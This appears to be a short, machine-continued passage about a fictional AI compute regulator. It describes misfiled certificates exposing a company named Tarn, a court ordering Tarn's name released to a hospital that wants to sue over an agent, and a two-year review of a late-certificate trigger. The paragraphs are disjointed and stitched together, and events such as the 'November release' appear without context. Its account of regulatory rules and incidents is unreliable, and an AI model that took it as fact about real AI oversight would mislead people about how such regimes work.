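The provider had sent two reminders, both to the one employee who handled these matters, and she was on leave. When an official called the company, a colleague found the receipt within an hour. The regulator deleted the name, and the provider replaced the code on both Tarn's earlier report and its account.

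Requiring two weak triggers did not protect Tarn. Every customer above 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP correctly sets off the first, so for these customers the rule effectively requires only one more trigger. A single misfiled certificate is then enough to expose one of them.

The November release was right, and it followed the urgent procedure. The office read the name that morning. Tarn heard about it the next day and confirmed that the agent was its own. The hospital wanted to sue, so it asked a court for the name, and the judge agreed.

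At the two-year review, the regulator publishes figures showing that late certificates led to nine files being opened, seven of them for companies that had passed their tests on time. The regulator keeps the trigger because the other two companies had refused to be tested. But the ten days now start only after the provider has spoken to someone at the company or logged three attempts to do so on different days.
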